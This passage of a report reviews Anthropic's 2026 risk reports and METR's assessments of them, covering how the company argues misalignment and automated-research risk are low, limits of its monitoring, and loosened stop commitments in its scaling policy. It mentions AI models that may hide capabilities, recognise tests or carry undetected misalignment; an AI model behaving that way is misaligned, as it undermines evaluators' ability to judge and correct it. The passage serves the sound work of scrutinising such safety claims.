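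Companies' own frameworks also determine what happens when a developer can't show that the risk is low enough, and these frameworks can change quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as current. By October 2026, the company was defending version 3. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the critic Nathan Calvin complained that the new version drops commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the policy has moved away from what Barnett and Thiergart propose, because the company would no longer be committed to stopping when it can't justify an assumption.

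### METR's reviews of Anthropic's low-risk claim

Anthropic's August 2026 report shows how a developer can argue that a risk is low without calculating a margin. On misalignment, it breaks the argument into claims and grades many of them in words. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally, and "somewhat likely" that catastrophic harm from such misalignment would be mitigated.

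Anthropic also acknowledges that its argument could be weakened if its models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, if relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale, or if models recognise tests more often than it thinks. These limitations correspond to the last item on the checklist, although it would be more useful to know what measurement would lead Anthropic to withdraw the claim.

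In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far too weak to confidently rule out misalignment. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, which makes a reassuring result weak evidence by Kaur's likelihood ratio.

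The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions while the company checked it. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and after reading them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Experts who saw only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

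In May, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that claim. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on extensive access to non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which works as a safety margin only if evaluators can tell when a model has crossed it.

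This is difficult partly because the tests have become too easy. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the day after the report itself, the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, which left Anthropic less sure of its conclusion. METR's agreement about misalignment also depends on the models' limited capabilities, so as models improve, Anthropic will have to show those limits again with tasks that the new models still fail.
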